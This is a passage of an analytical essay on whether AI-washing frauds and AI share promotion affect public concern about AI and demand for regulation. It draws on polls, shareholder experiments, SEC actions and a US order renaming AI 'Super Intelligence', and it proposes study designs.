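Hoes and Gilardi note that some critics already think warnings about an AI catastrophe serve technology companies' interests. A company that warns its product could endanger humanity is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. Voters who learned that several firms had claimed to have AI that did not exist might reasonably wonder whether the warnings were also made up.

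The Pew surveys show no fall in public concern since regulators began exposing such firms. This does not rule out some discounting, since concern might be even higher without the scandals. But most voters have probably never heard of Delphia or Presto, so those frauds are unlikely to have discredited anything for them.

Exposed frauds could also increase demand for regulation. After reading that workers in the Philippines entered the orders Presto credited to its AI, some voters might conclude that AI is too weak to need controlling, while others might conclude that AI companies lie and need supervision. Both groups would trust the industry less, but only the first would worry less about the technology.

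An experiment could test whether exposed AI washing makes people distrust developers' warnings in particular or doubt that AI is dangerous. Participants would read about an AI-washing case or an unrelated fraud, then a warning about AI from either a developer or a scientist with no financial stake in it. If exposed frauds make warnings sound like sales talk, the AI-washing case should reduce trust in the developer's warning more than in the scientist's. If trust in both fell equally, people would be doubting the danger itself, which would be more worrying for anyone trying to inform the public about it.

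### Shareholders as voters

Owning shares can change how people vote, according to a randomised study in Israel. Before the 2015 election, Jha and Shayo gave likely voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and paid them to trade actively for up to seven weeks, without sending them any political messages (*Valuing Peace*, 2019). Compared with people who received no assets, these voters shifted towards parties more supportive of the peace process.

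Jha and Shayo assigned the assets at random, so the result cannot simply reflect the politics of people who like investing. Participants also had no direct material incentive to vote a particular way. Trading made them less opposed to concessions for peace and more aware of the economic risks of conflict. They seem to have learned something about the economy as a whole from following their investments.

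*Valuing Peace* reports that Palestinian and Israeli assets had similar effects on the people who held them. Holders of Palestinian assets were more likely to connect the assets' performance with peace, but they were also less engaged in the experiment, and Israeli shares performed better during the study. How closely people follow an investment may therefore matter as much as what they own.

If this applies to AI, someone who buys an AI share and checks its price every day might become more aware of what restrictions would cost. They would also see news about accidents, lawsuits and safety, and could become more worried. Peace and conflict affect nearly every company in Israel, whereas a rule on AI models might hurt a chip maker and help a firm that competes with AI. Voters also have a less clear political choice on AI. Israeli parties took different positions on the peace process, but Persily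 saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the votes on data centres.

Jha and Shayo chose at random who received assets and let them keep trading for weeks. But buyers of promoted shares choose them, often because they already like AI, and many soon lose most of their money. Someone who bought Inno Holdings near its peak has little of that investment left to protect, and may want stricter rules on promoters without having changed their mind about AI.

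Investing might also change people's politics in ways unrelated to AI. *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021) reports a field experiment by Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo. According to a summary by PoliSciData, views on merit, personal responsibility and equality moved to the right among people who invested freely. They also favoured conservative policies in several areas. If such people then opposed AI regulation, the cause could be a general preference for less government, which investing in a supermarket might also have produced.

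Share ownership did not prevent opposition to data centres in 2026. About six in ten American adults own shares, directly or through funds. If the 72% who opposed a local data centre come from a similar population, at least a third of adults must both own shares and oppose a local data centre. They may still accept a company whose shares they own building one elsewhere, so this is weak evidence about their views on national rules.

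Promotion also has to change many voters' views to matter politically. If it persuaded 2% of voters to buy AI shares, and one in 20 of those buyers turned against regulation as a result, it would change the views of 0.1% of voters. Large investors can defend their stake more directly by funding political groups. According to Mills, the political network Leading the Future started in 2025 with pledges of about $100 million from donors including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, and its groups supported candidates from both parties.

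### How officials treat false AI claims

Officials who talk about AI washing mostly treat it as an investor protection issue. In a speech at Yale in February 2024, Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, warned companies that false claims about AI could break securities law. He also warned that reliance by many firms on the same few AI models could cause a financial crisis. Gensler presented these as separate problems and did not use one as evidence about the other.

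The SEC's more recent interest in AI companies is also about money. PYMNTS's *SEC’s AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026) links this interest to worries about infrastructure spending and circular financing, not to doubts about what the companies' models can do.

Official statements about a possible AI bubble come closer to judging the technology. In October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that valuations of AI-focused companies looked stretched, and listed disappointing progress in AI's capabilities or adoption among the things that could lower them. It did not treat the high valuations as a sign that AI itself was overrated. The following month, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies, which is a position on who should bear the losses.

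Investors could lose large sums on AI shares even while AI keeps improving. If legislators took a crash as proof that the technology had failed, they might stop preparing for the dangers of more capable AI. But a crash could also bring more scrutiny, because voters tend to ask who was responsible.

The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in Congress in November 2025, would raise penalties for fraud committed with the help of AI, such as cloning a banker's voice. A seller who makes up an AI trading robot but uses no AI would still face the existing penalties under ordinary fraud law.

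Politicians who want to restrict AI itself tend to cite how powerful it is. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, called AI a "national emergency" in early December 2026 and urged Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The case for such a ban depends on what the best systems can do, so false AI claims by a shoe company or a trading app would not affect it.

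### The government's new name for AI

The US government has itself adopted a more impressive name for AI. On 29 September, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued the same day, the order is meant to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Agencies must write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Giella quotes the order's explanation that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities".

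AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field, which does not yet exist. The order applies "Super Intelligence" to everything that US law calls AI. The statute's definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so a program that recommends films counts as Super Intelligence under the order.

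The legal position could still change. The order leaves existing legal definitions as they are for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). That period ended on 28 November.

Use of the new name, "Super Intelligence" (SI), is inconsistent. Giella found both terms on the websites of several departments. The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but half of the 12 projects listed from one of its offices had "AI" in their descriptions. The SEC now has an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, and WilmerHale tells its clients that the federal government now calls AI "SI". California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve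 the new term for systems at or close to superintelligence. Trump described people who still say "AI" as "the enemy".

The change could help promoters, because it gives them an argument they did not have in August. A company could describe simple prediction software as "Super Intelligence" and point to the government's definition, while its readers imagined a machine cleverer than any human. That would not necessarily protect it from a fraud case, because whether a statement is misleading depends on how investors would understand it in context.

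There is no good evidence yet that the name has changed marketing or public understanding. Giella documents confusion among agencies, not among voters or investors. To measure the effect on marketing, researchers could count how often small companies used the term in press releases before and after 29 September, and compare the trend with use in other countries. They would have to allow for AI developers already talking about superintelligence more often.

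Measuring public understanding would be easier. A pollster could ask half of a sample what "artificial intelligence" can do today and ask the other half the same about "super intelligence". Higher estimates from the second group would show that the name raises expectations, but not necessarily that it makes them less accurate, since many people underrate AI. Pollsters who switched terms for everyone could no longer tell whether a change since the last survey came from new opinions or new wording. Trump's remarks suggest that the name may worry people as well as reassure them. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said on 4 December, adding that this called for some care.

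### Promotion compared with other causes

Fear for jobs better explains political interest in AI. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The question covered all technology, but AI is the most likely reason for such a rapid rise. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo that they feared for the careers they were starting. Newsletter publishers may add to this fear by repeating forecasts of mass unemployment, but workers also hear about AI from employers, colleagues and the news.

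Far more people experience AI directly than through share promotion. About half of American adults use chatbots, while the first-day rise in Allbirds' shares probably attracted a few thousand retail buyers. Many voters can therefore judge AI from their own use and not only from advertisements. Wide use does not by itself explain demand for regulation, however, because using a chatbot can make someone more impressed by AI, more worried about it or bored with it.

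Data centres have the clearest link to political action, because voters passed measures against them and gave reasons. A proposed building also has a location, a date and neighbours who can organise. Incidents can also give officials a specific event to investigate. The unauthorised access that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus would need explaining whatever promoters had said about AI. But neither that disclosure nor the midterm polls shows how many voters had heard of such incidents, so it is harder to judge how much the incidents affected the importance voters gave to AI.

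AI developers' statements are the hardest cause to separate from investment promotion. Persily thought that executives' warnings had reinforced people's anxieties, and Mamo complained that the same executives had failed to explain how ordinary people would benefit. These executives also need to raise money, and an interview in which they predict that AI will transform the economy can reach both voters and investors. Promotion may have had a large effect on politics if it includes every statement that helps sell shares, but if it covers only newsletters, tiny companies and sham trading schemes, its effect is probably very small compared with that of jobs or data centres.

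An accurate warning about AI from a company about to sell shares may raise both the company's share price and public concern, but the effect on the price would not make the concern mistaken.

### Data that would isolate its share

The best test could come from a social media company removing misleading investment advertisements in stages. The company could start in a randomly chosen half of the country's media markets and extend the removal to the rest two months later. Researchers would survey people in both halves about what AI can do, whether the government should regulate it and which issue matters most. Nobody would see more false advertisements than before, although people in the second half would have to wait for protection.

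The surveys would have to be very large to detect a change in salience. If 1% of people name AI as their top issue, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5% requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² ≈ 7,700 people per group.

The real number would be higher because people in the same media market tend to resemble one another. Support for regulation is easier to study because far more people already have a view on it.

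Existing polls include useful questions but are too small to show whether investment promotion changes AI's place on the political agenda. A poll of 1,623 US citizens by The Economist/YouGov (2026), conducted from 20 to 23 November, asked about the most important issue, the speed of AI's progress, AI regulation and whether AI is capable of research. If 1% chose AI as the most important issue, that would be about 16 people, too few to compare newsletter readers with everyone else. At that rate, a year of weekly polls of this size would include more than 800, but the pollster would also need to ask which investment promotions respondents had seen.

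To study officials, researchers could collect every hearing, bill and agency statement that mentions AI and note the stated reason for each, such as a fraud, an incident, a job forecast or a constituent's electricity costs. They could then check whether mentions of false AI claims led to proposals about investor protection or about AI itself. Comparing the dates with those of large promotional campaigns would show whether promotion came first, but not whether it caused the official attention, because a popular new model could prompt both.
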